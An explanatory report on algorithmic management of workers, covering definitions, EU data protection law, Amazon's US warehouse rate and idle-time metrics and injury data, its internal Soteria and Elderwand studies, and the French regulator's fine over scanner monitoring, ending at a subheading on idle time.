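# AI Monitoring and Control of Workers, and Whether It Makes AI Harder to Govern

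## What algorithmic management is and how it works

Algorithmic management is the use of software, with or without AI, to do part or all of a manager's work: assigning tasks, monitoring workers, evaluating their work, setting their pay and disciplining them. A ride-hailing app does this when it picks the driver for each trip. So does a warehouse system that times a worker's scans and alerts a supervisor when the pace drops. The practice developed on platforms, the companies that assign and pay for work through an app, and has since spread to warehouses, shops, hospitals and offices.

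Scholars have not settled on a definition of algorithmic management, according to *Implications of algorithmic management for work, employment and social dialogue* (Riso, Adăscăliței and Oosterwijk, 2025), a literature review for Eurofound, the EU agency that studies working conditions. *Regulating AI at Work*, a policy blueprint by the Oxford law professor Adams-Prassl, provides a usable one. It covers two practices, either of which is enough: collecting or creating information in order to organise, monitor, supervise or evaluate work, and using that information to support, augment or fully automate decisions about working conditions.

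Algorithmic management differs from record-keeping in the purpose of the data. A time clock that only feeds the payroll keeps records, but it becomes part of a management system once software ranks staff by punctuality and a manager reads the ranking. AI that helps people do their tasks, such as a translation tool or a coding assistant, also falls outside the definition, but it can easily become a monitoring tool. This happens, for example, when an employer counts how often each programmer accepts a coding assistant's suggestions and uses the count in an appraisal, even if the assistant works exactly as before.

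Platforms automate more of management than conventional workplaces do. Platform software typically assigns, monitors and coordinates work in real time, with almost no human involvement. In conventional firms, Riso and colleagues find, software more often supports a manager, who sees a dashboard or a suggested rota and makes the final decision. They still think its use in conventional firms raises the greater privacy problem, because office employees may not expect to be monitored the way platform riders do.

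### Origins

In the 1880s the American engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor began timing factory workers with a stopwatch, splitting each job into its movements and setting a standard time for it. Assembly lines later built the pace into the machinery. Kellogg, Valentine and Christin (2020) call this technical control in *Algorithms at Work*, a review of several hundred studies. They quote Richard Edwards, an earlier writer on the subject, who wrote that the line worker became "nearly as much locked in place as the machinery". After the Second World War large firms added bureaucratic control, which works through job descriptions, scripts, checklists and promotion ladders but leaves much of the evaluation to supervisors.

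From the 1970s, call centres installed automatic call distributors, switches that pass each incoming call to the next free agent and could also log how long every call lasted and how long each agent stayed off the line. By the early 1990s, researchers were studying how such records of response time and absence from the terminal affected workers.

The term "algorithmic management" came later, from *Working with Machines* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2015), a study based on interviews with 21 Uber and Lyft drivers in 13 American cities. The researchers checked the drivers' accounts against interviews with 12 passengers, 128 posts from drivers' forums, and 132 official blog posts and other company materials. They defined algorithmic management as "software algorithms that assume managerial functions", together with the institutional arrangements around them, and identified three such functions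 in the apps. The software offered each trip to a driver, usually the nearest, who had about 15 seconds to accept. It coloured a map to show where demand had pushed fares up, so that drivers would go there. It also tracked each driver's average passenger rating and the share of offered trips they accepted, and low numbers could lead to deactivation, the closing of the driver's account. This let a few human managers in each city oversee hundreds or thousands of drivers.

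Some functions influenced drivers more than others. More than half of the drivers ignored the fare map, in part because prices changed too fast to act on, sometimes by the second. The acceptance rate had more influence because every refusal lowered it, even when a woman refused a male passenger with no photograph at night. Drivers who understood the software could work around it. One had learned that Lyft widened a driver's pick-up radius the longer the driver waited online, and switched the app off and on at traffic lights to avoid distant requests. Most drivers were still fairly content with how the apps assigned trips, and many valued choosing their own hours. But 19 of the 21 drove part time, and the group had been driving for about five months on average. People who depend on an app for their whole income might have answered differently.

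### One worker's data, step by step

Kellogg and colleagues describe a warehouse system, reported in 2012, that contains most of the elements of algorithmic management. A handheld scanner recorded lateness and time spent searching a bin that did not hold the right item. Software turned these events into a score and alerted a manager if the score stayed below expectations. None of this requires AI, but following a picker's data through such a system shows where AI does make a difference.

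Algorithmic management begins with a sensor or a log. Each time a worker scans an item, ordinary software follows a fixed rule to record the worker's number, the item, the place and the time. Machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in data instead of following rules that someone wrote out, can process material that a simple log cannot hold. A speech model turns a phone call into a transcript, and a vision model labels the footage from a camera in a van. This introduces a new kind of error, because the model's label is a probable guess, while a scan either happened or didn't.

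The software then computes metrics. It divides the number of scans by the hours worked to get the worker's rate, and it adds up the gaps between scans as idle time. The arithmetic is simple, but someone has to decide what counts. A gap may be a toilet break, a jammed conveyor or a colleague asking for help, and all three look the same in the log. Language models, the technology behind chatbots, let employers score more aspects of work. For example, they can grade a transcript for politeness or empathy against written criteria.

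The system then compares the worker's performance with a fixed target or with that of other workers. Machine learning could make the system fairer by predicting how long a particular order should take, given the distance and the weight of the goods. Klick Health, a Canadian consulting firm, used a machine-learning tool to calculate the average time for various tasks and to warn managers when a project was slipping. However, a worker cannot easily check a prediction, unlike a fixed target of 100 items an hour.

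The result goes into a score, perhaps a weighted sum of rate and accuracy. A program can also learn the weights from past records, and the score may then be a prediction. For example, one consulting firm in the review by Kellogg and colleagues used its data to flag employees at high risk of leaving.

After scoring a worker, the software issues a nudge or a penalty, and a simple if-then rule can trigger either. Uber, for instance, pressed drivers to go home when three passengers in a row reported feeling unsafe. A learned model can choose the message or bonus most likely to influence a particular person, and a language model can write the warning and answer the worker's reply. At this stage, it matters most to the worker whether the penalty waits for human review. That means a check by someone with the information, time and authority to change the software's decision, so a supervisor approving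 every alert unread doesn't count.

Finally, the employer or the software sets a new target. Suppose five pickers scan 80, 90, 100, 110 and 120 items an hour, and the target is their average, 100. After being warned, the two slowest speed up to 100. The average is now 106, so three workers miss the target instead of two. The target rises because the employer chose to compare workers with one another instead of using a fixed number, and a spreadsheet is enough to do this.

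Adams-Prassl notes that commercial products mix these techniques, so a single system may combine a chatbot, a predictive model trained on data and many hand-written rules. The rules are usually the easiest part to audit. They can affect a worker as much as the AI can, but a law that covers only AI may not apply to them.

### Six forms of control

Kellogg and colleagues divide employers' uses of these systems into six types, two for each of a manager's traditional jobs of directing, evaluating and disciplining workers. Researchers have widely adopted the scheme; Wood (2024), in *Algorithmic Management*, counted more than 1,000 citations.

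| Manager's job | Form | What the software does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directing | Restricting | Shows some options and withholds others | Delivery apps let riders choose only among the shifts and orders on the screen |
| Directing | Recommending | Suggests the choice the employer prefers | A helpline's software moves urgent messages to the top of the queue |
| Evaluating | Recording | Logs behaviour in fine detail, often in real time | Fleet systems track a trucker's speed, braking and lane departures |
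| Evaluating | Rating | Turns data and customers' opinions into a score or a forecast | Passengers give a driver one to five stars |
| Disciplining | Replacing | Removes low scorers and brings in substitutes | A platform deactivates a driver whose rating falls below a threshold |
| Disciplining | Rewarding | Gives compliant workers more work, pay or points | A sales office displays closed deals as shots in a basketball game |

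The same form can serve very different purposes. The helpline in the table, the American charity Crisis Text Line, used machine learning to find that the word "ibuprofen" in a message was 16 times more likely than "suicide" to predict a need for emergency aid. Its volunteers then reached high-risk texters in 39 seconds instead of 120. A telecommunications company used a machine-learning model to recommend which customers its salespeople should pursue. The salespeople depended on commission, could not see the basis for the advice and often disagreed with it, so they only pretended to follow it. The company eventually fired many of them.

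According to the review, algorithmic management differs from the assembly line and the rule book because the software covers more of a worker's behaviour, responds at once, adjusts as people interact with it and is harder to understand. It is hard to understand because companies keep their methods secret, most people lack the technical training to follow them, and some machine-learning models are hard even for specialists to explain.

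The scheme is openly based on labour process theory, which holds that employers and workers have opposed interests in how much effort a wage buys. This gives it a slant, because people who start from that theory tend to see control in any tool that coordinates people. The evidence presented with the scheme also shows that technology does not by itself determine working conditions. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, left workers competing for jobs and constantly on call, while CloudFactory offered similar work but let people choose their hours more freely.

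### Why employers adopt these systems

The most obvious reason companies use algorithmic management is to coordinate work. No human dispatcher could match several thousand drivers with passengers in seconds. The telecommunications company BT built an algorithm to assign jobs to its travelling repair engineers, and engineers helped design it. According to Adams-Prassl, BT got the savings it had hoped for and the engineers kept a say in their schedules. Small gains also add up across a large workforce. According to a 2016 estimate, saving one minute per driver per day could be worth almost $15 million to the parcel company UPS.

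Employers also monitor workers for safety, a goal that workers often share. Data on braking and acceleration can show that a driver is tired before an accident happens. Fraud is also a problem. Some platform workers falsify their GPS position to get better orders, and employers that never meet their workers need some way to confirm who is using an account, so some use biometric checks.

Software can apply one standard to everybody, whereas human supervisors have favourites and bad days. Some of the research reviewed by Kellogg and colleagues supports the hope that this makes treatment fairer. Clients on online labour platforms at first discriminated against workers from poorer countries, and data on the quality of each person's work helped those workers to overcome the stereotype. In another study, employers that settled disputes through personal relationships could fall further short of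 due process than employers that used algorithmic procedures. But a rule that treats all refusals alike will sometimes be wrong, as it was for the woman who refused a stranger at night. A model trained on biased decisions will also repeat the bias consistently.

### Three ideas from EU data protection law

Much of the legal argument over these systems concerns the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, which has applied since May 2018.

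*Principles relating to processing of personal data* sets out the rule of data minimisation, which says that personal data must be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose in hand. A warehouse has to know where a parcel is, but the employer must be able to justify also keeping the number of seconds between one person's scans. The same article ties data to the specific purposes for which the employer collected it. This is the law's main defence against function creep, the use of data or equipment for purposes beyond the one that justified collecting or installing it.

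Legitimate interest is one of six legal grounds for handling personal data under the GDPR. An employer that relies on it must have a genuine and lawful aim, need the data to achieve it, and show that the worker's interests and rights do not outweigh it. Employers use this ground because they can rarely rely on consent. According to European guidance cited by Adams-Prassl, employers have so much power over their staff that consent is almost never freely given. The employer does the weighing first, but a regulator or court may later review it and disagree. Adams-Prassl would bar employers from using this ground for algorithmic management, allowing only data processing that the employment contract strictly requires, that a law demands or that protects someone's vital interests. Employers would then need another legal ground for some fraud checks, which the GDPR's preamble treats as a legitimate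 interest.

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are made without human involvement and have legal or similarly serious effects on them, such as automatic dismissal. There are exceptions where the decision is necessary for a contract, where a law authorises it or where the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the worker can still demand human intervention, state a view and contest the outcome. Because the article covers only "solely" automated decisions, an employer can put a person at the end of the process and argue that it no longer applies, which is why courts and regulators care whether the human review was real. The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 avoids this problem by covering systems that "take or support" decisions, but it protects only platform workers.

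The EU is revising the GDPR. In October 2026, White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states had agreed on their position on a package of amendments, but that the European Parliament had not yet settled its own. According to a European Trade Union Institute study described in Turki's *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (2026), the original proposal would weaken the data rights of every worker in the EU.

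Even at full strength, data protection law governs information and affects the work itself only indirectly. Aloisi and De Stefano (2026) observe in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* that an employer can comply with all of it and still set unreasonable targets. Who gets to decide what is reasonable is a question about power, and the answer may change when an employer knows a worker's pace to the second and the worker does not know the formula. Whether the systems injure people, wear them down or reduce their income is a question about harm, which needs evidence from particular workplaces. The most speculative question is whether people who grow used to taking orders from software they cannot question will find it harder to keep more capable AI under democratic oversight, meaning the ability of voters, legislatures, courts, regulators and workers' organisations to see,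 contest and change how others use it.

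## Amazon's American warehouses: work rates, idle time and injuries

Amazon is the second-largest private employer in the United States, and its warehouses are among the best documented examples of algorithmic management outside platform work. The fullest account is *The "Injury-Productivity Trade-off"* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Health, Education, Labor and Pensions (HELP) Committee. The committee's chairman at the time was Senator Bernie Sanders, a long-standing critic of Amazon, and the company disputes most of the report's conclusions. Amazon's methods of measuring work are less disputed, because much of the information about them comes from the company's own letters and documents.

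### From scan to warning

Most entry-level workers stow goods, pick them for orders or pack them. In some warehouses, a robot brings a tall set of shelves to a fixed workstation, where the picker takes out an item, scans it and puts it in a bin. In others, pickers go to the goods with a handheld scanner. Workers scan their badges at the start of a shift, so the software can link every later scan to a person.

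Amazon derives three measures from these records. The first is the rate. Individual workers in robotic warehouses told the committee that Amazon expected 220 to 350 items an hour from stowers, 350 to 450 from pickers, and as many as 600, or one every six seconds, from workers at a machine that heat-seals small packages. Only one picker mentioned 450. An internal Amazon study from about 2021 put the average for pickers in robotic warehouses at roughly 266 items an hour.

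Takt time is a manufacturing term for the pace a factory needs to meet demand. At Amazon it means the seconds between one scan and the next, and some workstations display a timer that restarts with each scan. One worker had to average 13 seconds or less across his shift, including time spent stretching or in the toilet, and another had to average seven. A packer near St. Louis had a card that allowed her 37 seconds per box, whether the box held one item or thirty.

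The third measure is idle time. Amazon told the committee that "unknown idle time" builds up when a worker is logged off for a total of at least 30 minutes without a valid reason, or is logged on but inactive. Once this exceeds an hour in a shift, the system also logs "time off task". The rule used to be stricter. In 2020 Amazon began counting time off task after a five-minute gap between scans. France's data protection authority has fined Amazon for measuring such intervals too closely.

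This invented but realistic shift shows how the measures interact. A picker works a ten-hour shift with two half-hour breaks and scans 2,250 items in the remaining nine hours. Her rate is 250 an hour and her takt time is 14.4 seconds. During those nine hours, she spends 38 minutes not scanning: 18 on two trips to the toilet, 14 waiting for a jammed conveyor and 6 talking to a supervisor. In the other 502 minutes, her rate was 269 an hour. If Amazon expects 260, she has missed the target because of the gaps, even though she was fast enough while she was picking.

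A manager may also come to her station to ask where she was during the 38 minutes. If the manager excuses the jam and the conversation, 18 minutes remain and she is probably safe. If the manager excuses only the conversation, 32 remain and she could get a written warning. In a similar case in December 2023, a worker at a warehouse in DuPont, Washington, explained that he had 48 minutes of idle time because he had needed the toilet several times. His manager excused 14 minutes for the walk there and back, and gave him a first written warning for the other 34. Further warnings can lead to dismissal. Workers told the committee that managers sometimes raise a gap days or weeks later, when it is hard to remember what caused it, and one worker carried a notebook for this reason.

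Each week Amazon ranks people who do the same job in the same building by speed, and the slowest five percent may receive a warning. Among 200 pickers, that is ten people, however fast the group as a whole is working. The rule applies only to workers who have worked at least 160 hours at Amazon and have done the job for at least five hours that week. In 2020, workers also had to be at or below half the expected rate to receive a warning. The picker in the example, at 250 against a target of 260, would not have been warned under that rule. The committee could not establish whether this condition still applies, which makes it hard to judge how harsh the system is.

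In its published reply to the committee, Amazon said that it bases expectations on what a site's team achieves in a given week, adjusted for factors such as the season, and that the vast majority of workers meet them. It has repeatedly denied having fixed quotas, and it told the committee that it dismisses very few people for working too slowly. The committee called the denial of fixed quotas a word game. Amazon is right that its expectations change, but workers can still be disciplined for missing them, and the expectations can keep rising, as they did for the five pickers described earlier. Several states now require warehouse employers to disclose their quotas in writing.

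Human managers are involved throughout, although software often selects the workers they talk to. At several sites, junior managers had to "audit" the slowest workers every shift. A program called Apollo prompted them to ask a stower for her rate and takt time from the last shift, and showed the expected answers, a rate of 250 items an hour and a takt time of 12 seconds. Senior managers judged the junior ones partly on whether they did these audits. One junior manager disliked the audits because the slow worker might just be having a bad day.

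### Games at the workstation

Amazon also installs computer games at many workstations. Workers advance in them by completing tasks faster and can see how colleagues are doing. The company says the games are voluntary and meant to make work more engaging. However, the committee saw an internal auditing tool with a message to managers that workers who play become 20 percent more productive over time.

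Workers make up games of their own too. Cheon and Erickson (2025), in *Fulfillment of the Work Games*, interviewed 16 Amazon warehouse workers and did two years of ethnographic research, which included observing workers' online communities. They found discrepancies between the labour the system recorded and the labour people had put in, and someone had to sort these out by hand. Workers felt the company treated them as numbers, and they responded with what they called "tricks" for dealing with the tracking system.

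Cheon and Erickson interpret the tricks using an idea from the sociologist Michael Burawoy, who worked in a factory where the workers made a game of beating their quotas. Winning was satisfying and relieved the boredom, but it also increased the employer's output. On this view, a worker can resist a system and consent to it in the same act. The researchers therefore distinguish active and passive "consent-resistance" from resistance without consent. Sixteen interviews cannot show how common each type is, but they suggest that even if many workers outwit the scanner, this may pose little threat to the way Amazon uses it.

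### How dangerous are the warehouses?

The Senate investigation lasted 18 months. Nearly 500 current and former workers sent in accounts, committee staff interviewed 135 people, and workers supplied more than 1,400 documents, photographs and videos. Amazon provided 285 documents, nearly half of them training materials for first-aid staff, and no internal emails. It also gave the committee a briefing on ergonomics and tours of two buildings.

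Amazon objects that the 135 people interviewed are about 0.018 percent of its frontline workforce. Self-selection is a bigger problem than the sample's size, because people who have been hurt have more reason to contact a senator. The interviews are good evidence of how the system works, but they can't reliably show how often it injures people. To measure that, the committee used the injury records for 2017 to 2023 that Amazon and other employers must file with the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal safety regulator.

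In 2023 Amazon's warehouses had 6.54 recordable injuries per 100 full-time workers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put the average at 4.8 for all warehouses and 5.4 for those with at least 1,000 employees. An injury is recordable if it requires more than first aid or leads to time off, restricted duties, a transfer, loss of consciousness or death. The rate is the number of cases per 200,000 hours worked, roughly what 100 full-time employees work in a year.

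Amazon prefers to compare itself with other large warehouses. But in 2023 it ran 168 of the 255 large warehouses and employed nearly 80 percent of their workers, so its own injury rate largely determines the average. Suppose one company employs 80 percent of an industry's workers and has six injuries per 100 workers, while all the other companies have three. The industry average is then 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 3 = 5.4. The dominant company looks only 11 percent worse than average, although its injury rate is twice that of its competitors. When the committee removed Amazon's sites from the national data, Amazon's injury rate was nearly double that of the remaining warehouses in each of the seven years.

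Amazon replies that the buildings in its comparison have 1,400 employees on average, so smaller warehouses would not be a suitable comparison. Size may well matter, but this does not answer the objection that Amazon is largely being compared with itself. The fairest test would compare Amazon's large buildings with the 87 that other companies run, but neither side relies on it.

Amazon also reports part of its network under courier and express delivery, where its 2023 rate of 6.3 was well below the industry's 9.7. But many courier companies employ their own drivers, while Amazon's van drivers mostly work for contractors. According to the Strategic Organizing Center's *Failure to Deliver*, published in May 2025, Amazon moved 393 sites from the warehouse category to the courier category in its 2021 reports, with no discernible change in the work. The Center is a campaign group backed by labour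 unions, but its figures come from the same OSHA records.

The choice of starting year matters as well. The committee's figures are:

| Year | Amazon warehouses, injuries per 100 workers | All warehouses with 1,000 or more employees |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9.01 | 5.8 |
| 2020 | 6.59 | 5.5 |
| 2021 | 7.64 | 6.7 |
| 2022 | 6.97 | 6.8 |
| 2023 | 6.54 | 5.4 |

Amazon correctly says that its recordable injury rate fell by 28 percent between 2019 and 2023. But 2019 was an unusually bad year, with a rate 24 percent higher than in 2017. Measured from 2017, the improvement is about 10 percent.

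Amazon and the Strategic Organizing Center also disagree about which injuries are serious. The Center counts cases in which a worker misses work or has to move to lighter duties, and by that measure Amazon's warehouses had 5.9 serious injuries per 100 workers in 2024, against 3.0 elsewhere. Amazon objects that OSHA does not define these cases as serious. It prefers to count only injuries that cause lost time, on which it does better than most comparable companies. Light duty accounts for the whole gap, because Amazon's warehouses have fewer lost-time cases per worker than other warehouses. The Nation (2024) reported a calculation by the National Employment Law Project, a workers' rights group, that put Amazon's light-duty rate at 5.1 and that of other warehouses at 1.6. An employer that offers injured people easier tasks will have fewer lost-time cases without having prevented any injuries.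 Light duty may be better for workers than staying home, but it makes the lost-time rate a poor measure of how dangerous the original job was.

The true injury numbers could also be higher. Dozens of workers told the committee that Amazon's on-site first-aid staff had delayed sending them to a doctor, which can keep an injury out of the official count. Amazon denies this and says an OSHA investigation of its record-keeping found only small clerical errors.

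### The figures for 2024 and 2025

Injuries have continued to fall. In 2024 the rate in Amazon's warehouses was 6.2, according to the Strategic Organizing Center, against 3.7 in other companies' warehouses. But 38 percent of Amazon's workforce was at sites where the injury rate had gone up. Serious injuries also rose from 770 to 1,032 in the week of the Prime Day sale. Those are counts, so longer hours and extra staff explain some of the increase. But the Center adds that, according to internal documents seen by the Senate committee, the injury rate also peaked during the busiest weeks.

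In spring 2026, Amazon reported that the recordable injury rate in its American warehouses fell another 16 percent in 2025, and 39 percent over six years. The lost-time rate did not change from 2024. A 16 percent drop from the 2024 figure gives a rate of about 5.2, which would be Amazon's best in years but still well above the 3.7 that other warehouses recorded in 2024. The six-year figure again starts from the 2019 peak, which Amazon puts at 8.7, according to The Star's *Amazon claims warehouses are getting safer. Critics say progress is too slow* (2025). In 2021, Amazon promised to halve its injury rate by 2025. By the Center's calculation, that meant reaching 3.3 across the whole network, and the latest reductions would bring it to only about 5.

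Amazon attributes the improvement to training, 10.4 million safety inspections, better-designed equipment and robots that do some of the lifting. Its account of 2025 mentions no change to rates, idle time or discipline for slow work. *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem* (Fadilpasic, 2026) reports that a new AI scheduling system went badly and caused trouble with managers. *How Union Members Organized to Hold Amazon Accountable*, from Open Society Foundations, describes how union members at a New York warehouse won a state investigation after injuries there.

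### Project Soteria

Amazon itself has studied whether the pace of work injures people. The committee learned of the two main projects from testimony in a legal case in Washington State, and Amazon then released a few documents about them. Outsiders therefore have incomplete information about both.

Project Soteria began in 2020 to find out why the total injury rate in Amazon's warehouses was 40 percent lower in the first months of the Covid-19 pandemic than in 2019. The team analysed more than four million data points on about 423,000 employees over 28 weeks and tested 42 possible factors, from the weight people lifted to the number of warnings they received.

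Injuries were more common with higher demand, more items handled per hour and more total weight lifted. At some sites, a worker's risk of injury doubled after a first warning for working too slowly. The team suggested stress and fear of dismissal as the reason. It also estimated that every 15 additional hours of flexible time off reduced the likelihood of a reported injury by 15 percent.

Amazon had paused speed-related discipline in March 2020 and temporarily allowed unlimited unpaid time off. The team proposed keeping the pause while it continued its research, and testing more generous time off at some sites. Leaders rejected both ideas. According to the team's August 2020 paper, leaders wanted proposals that would reduce injuries "without negatively impacting rate/productivity" or on-time delivery.

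The team then calculated that pickers could increase their rate from 282 to 341 items an hour without more injuries, but only if Amazon made seven other changes, including full staffing and an increase of more than 600 percent in unpaid time off. Another of the changes was a large increase in warnings, even though the same paper had linked warnings to injury. The committee found no sign that Amazon adopted this plan. Amazon did accept a smaller suggestion. When it resumed disciplining people for slow work in October 2020, it disciplined the slowest three percent instead of the slowest five, but it has since returned to five.

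Two later proposals concerned the work itself. In 2021 a Washington warehouse tried moving pickers to another job for at least a quarter of the shift. Musculoskeletal disorders, such as strains and sprains, fell by half. These disorders made up about 57 percent of Amazon's recordable injuries in 2024. The picking rate dropped from 300 to 260 at first, but by the end of the trial it was higher than at the start. Amazon says it uses some form of job rotation, though the committee could not connect this to the trial. In 2022 the team proposed a pause of 10 to 15 seconds before each new set of shelves arrived at a workstation.

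Amazon asked a second internal team, Core AI, which included economists and engineers, to check the analysis. Core AI concluded that faster workers were hurt less often. People who averaged 250 items an hour had little more than half the injury rate of those who averaged 100. The team suggested that slower workers might be more "frail", meaning intrinsically more likely to be injured, and recommended against testing the pause. Amazon dropped the test and instead tried more frequent safety meetings for new staff, which it reported reduced strains and sprains.

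Core AI's team compared speed and injury on the same day and could not follow individuals over time, a serious weakness that its paper acknowledges. A person who slowed down because of a sore shoulder and then reported it would count as a slow worker who got hurt. The team also did not know each person's target rate, so it could not test whether high targets make people rush. Soteria's finding about warnings has a similar problem, which the committee does not emphasise. Someone already in pain may slow down, get a warning for it and report the injury afterwards, so the warning would appear to have doubled the risk even though it did not cause the injury.

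Amazon now calls Soteria flawed and says it never used the work. It also points out that a Washington judge ruled in 2024 that the state had failed to show the pace of work was hazardous, after a 2023 trial that included testimony about the study. That ruling, which Amazon says was upheld on appeal, is evidence in the company's favour, but it concerns only what one regulator managed to prove. Leaders had also rejected Soteria's first proposals in 2020, two years before Core AI's criticism, citing productivity rather than poor methods.

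### Project Elderwand

Project Elderwand, from about 2021, examined how many items a picker in a robotic warehouse can handle before the strain on the lower back becomes too great. The team put the upper limit at 1,940 in a ten-hour shift, or about 216 per working hour. The average picker handled 2,398, and at some sites the number exceeded 3,000.

The team estimated that keeping to the limit would reduce the risk of musculoskeletal disorders by 19.1 percent. It seems to have assumed that risk falls in proportion to repetitions, because 19.1 percent is exactly the reduction in repetitions from 2,398 to 1,940. The same document includes an estimate that each additional 100 items raises injury risk by 0.7 to 0.9 percent, which would make the benefit only 3 to 4 percent. It is plausible that the limit would reduce risk, but the size of the reduction is very uncertain.

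The team wanted to enforce the limit through an existing program that offers workers a 30-second break every hour. The new version would track each worker's count and stop assigning tasks to anyone going too fast. Amazon ran a small preliminary trial to check for disruption to operations. According to the plan, the sample would be too small to show any effect on injuries.

Amazon says the intervention proved ineffective in the trial. Its witness in Washington said more specifically that the software could not enforce the upper limit. If so, the trial did not test whether slowing people down would protect their backs, because the tool failed to slow them down. Amazon could have lowered the expected rate instead, but it did not adopt the limit in any form.

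### Speed or measurement?

Speed and measurement are easy to confuse at Amazon because they occur together. An employer can record every scan without asking anyone to hurry, and workers on an old-fashioned conveyor belt can face a dangerous pace even though nothing is recorded about them.

The argument that working fast causes injuries rests mainly on physical strain. Amazon's own ergonomics policy classes musculoskeletal disorders as "very likely" when a worker repeats a movement often and for much of the shift. The job-rotation trial also supports this argument, although it covered one warehouse for about three months. Another internal study, from 2022, found a strong correlation between productivity and injuries at robotic warehouses but a weak one or none at several other types of site. It did not account for differences such as how long people had worked there.

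Amazon's main counterargument is that deliveries have become faster while injuries have fallen. But Amazon attributes the faster deliveries to moving goods closer to customers and cutting out steps, not to people working harder. If so, delivery times are a poor measure of how many items a picker lifts in an hour, and the trend cannot show whether lifting more items causes injuries. The evidence as a whole makes it likely that very repetitive work at high speed injures some people, but it does not show how much of Amazon's excess injury rate such work explains.

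Measurement could itself cause harm by making safe behaviour look like lost time. Workers described skipping step stools because fetching one would lower their rate, and avoiding the toilet because it would add to their idle time. One woman returned to full duties after an injury, took large doses of painkillers and still had several talks with managers about her rate. These accounts make the mechanism believable, but they all involve a target or the threat of a warning, so they show the effect of measurement that has consequences for the worker.

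The closest thing to a test came in the spring of 2020, when Amazon stopped monitoring work rates in early March and paused warnings for slow work about two weeks later. Idle time went up and injuries went down. But unlimited unpaid time off also began in March, and the pandemic was changing much else about the warehouses. The threat of discipline also remained, because managers wrote more warnings for behaviour, attendance and safety once they could not write them for speed. Soteria used a statistical model to try to separate these influences, but with so many changes in a few weeks, its estimates could easily have attributed the effect of one change to another. A national survey has since linked monitoring to injury, but it cannot isolate what happens at Amazon.

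A better experiment would turn off individual monitoring at some randomly chosen sites without changing the workload, and lower the target at others while keeping the monitoring. No such study of Amazon's warehouses is known. Elderwand's proposal does at least show that the data can also be used to slow workers down, since Amazon would have used the count that now identifies the slowest pickers to tell the fastest ones when to rest.

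## Amazon France: how finely an employer may measure work

French officials and judges have considered how closely an employer may measure work even if nobody gets hurt. The CNIL, France's data protection authority, fined Amazon €32 million in December 2023 and declared three of its measures of warehouse work illegal. Two years later the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, found all three lawful and cut the fine to €15 million, but agreed with the CNIL that Amazon had kept too much data for too long.

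### From the inspections to the ruling

The CNIL began investigating after press articles about Amazon's French warehouses, and it also received complaints from employees, according to its *Employee monitoring* (2024). In November 2019 its inspectors visited two of the warehouses, Lauwin-Planque in the north and Montélimar in the south-east, and the offices of Amazon France Logistique, the subsidiary that runs Amazon's large French warehouses. The two warehouses had 2,714 employees and more than 3,000 temporary workers, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Minimised work surveillance exists under the GDPR*, a legal commentary that favours the workers' side. All of Amazon's French warehouses together had 6,200 employees and 21,000 temporary workers in 2019.

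The French workers used scanners much like those in the American warehouses. Amazon's software used the scans to calculate 43 indicators of quality, along with measures of productivity and inactivity. A supervisor could look up a worker's latest error, the time of each scan, the number of items scanned in the past hour and any interruptions. The software closely tracked four "direct" tasks (receiving, storing, picking and packing goods) but could not fully track "indirect" tasks, such as moving bins or training a colleague. Amazon sent an "awareness letter" to workers who built up too much idle time, or whose performance fell by more than 10 percent from one week to the next. The letter was meant to start a conversation about retraining, but Wolters Kluwer notes that disciplinary sanctions followed some of these letters.

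The CNIL imposed the fine on 27 December 2023 and announced it the following month. It was about 3 percent of the subsidiary's 2021 turnover, according to *Surveillance des salariés* (2024), a page on the French government information site Vie publique. In setting the amount, the CNIL took into account that the system put several thousand people under continuous pressure and gave Amazon an advantage over other online retailers. The fine also covered some simpler failings. Until April 2020, Amazon did not make sure that temporary workers received its privacy policy before it collected their data. Its security camera notices left out required information, and several people viewed the footage through one shared account with a weak password.

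Amazon appealed in March 2024, according to Reuters' *Amazon appeals $34.6 million fine by French regulator over staff monitoring* (2024). Amazon did not contest the failings over temporary workers and cameras, so the main issue was the scanner data. The Council of State ruled on 23 December 2025, six years after the inspections.

### The three indicators

| Amazon's name | What triggers it | Amazon's reason for it |
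|---|---|---|
| Stow Machine Gun | A worker storing goods scans two items less than 1.25 seconds apart | To catch storage errors and unsafe handling |
| Idle time | A scanner is inactive for more than ten consecutive minutes during a direct task | To find technical faults, workers who need help and unauthorised breaks |
| Latency under ten minutes | A scanner is inactive for one to ten minutes (around breaks, according to the court; at any time, according to the CNIL's announcement) | To check that people are at their stations |

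Amazon relied on legitimate interest as its legal ground for all three indicators. The CNIL accepted that the company had a genuine interest in quality, safety and efficient work, but disagreed with it about whether the indicators were necessary and whether the workers' interests outweighed the company's. In weighing those interests, the CNIL drew on the French labour code, which lets an employer restrict workers' rights only as far as the task justifies. It also considered what workers could reasonably expect, and the anxiety people may feel when they lose control over information about themselves.

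### Scans less than 1.25 seconds apart

The Stow Machine Gun indicator flags people for working too fast. Storing an item takes several steps, including scanning both the item and its location, so Amazon argued that storing two items within 1.25 seconds probably meant a mistake or a safety risk. In its public response to the fine, Amazon added that workers need time to inspect each parcel and to get into a good posture when they reach or twist.

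The CNIL accepted Amazon's aim but objected to how Amazon pursued it. To catch a scan that came too soon, the software had to track all of a worker's storage work to the nearest second. The CNIL thought employees could expect some monitoring but not this much, and found that Amazon already had plenty of other indicators for checking quality.

According to PPC Land, a trade news site that quotes the ruling at length, the judges thought Amazon used the alert to find and correct errors. In their view, it did not pressure anyone to complete a task at a particular speed. It also applied only to storing goods, one of the four direct tasks.

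The numbers support the court on speed. A worker who stored an item every 1.25 seconds would store 2,880 an hour. The highest rate that American stowers said they were expected to meet was 350 an hour. If French expectations were at all similar, the alert would go off only at about eight times the highest expected pace, so it would be useless as a target.

However, the CNIL objected to constant observation, and an indicator can be intrusive without making anyone hurry. But the CNIL had accepted the scanner system, which weakens its argument. The scanners would still log the time of every scan without the indicator, so a ban would have removed the error flag without ending the observation.

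### Idle time of more than ten minutes

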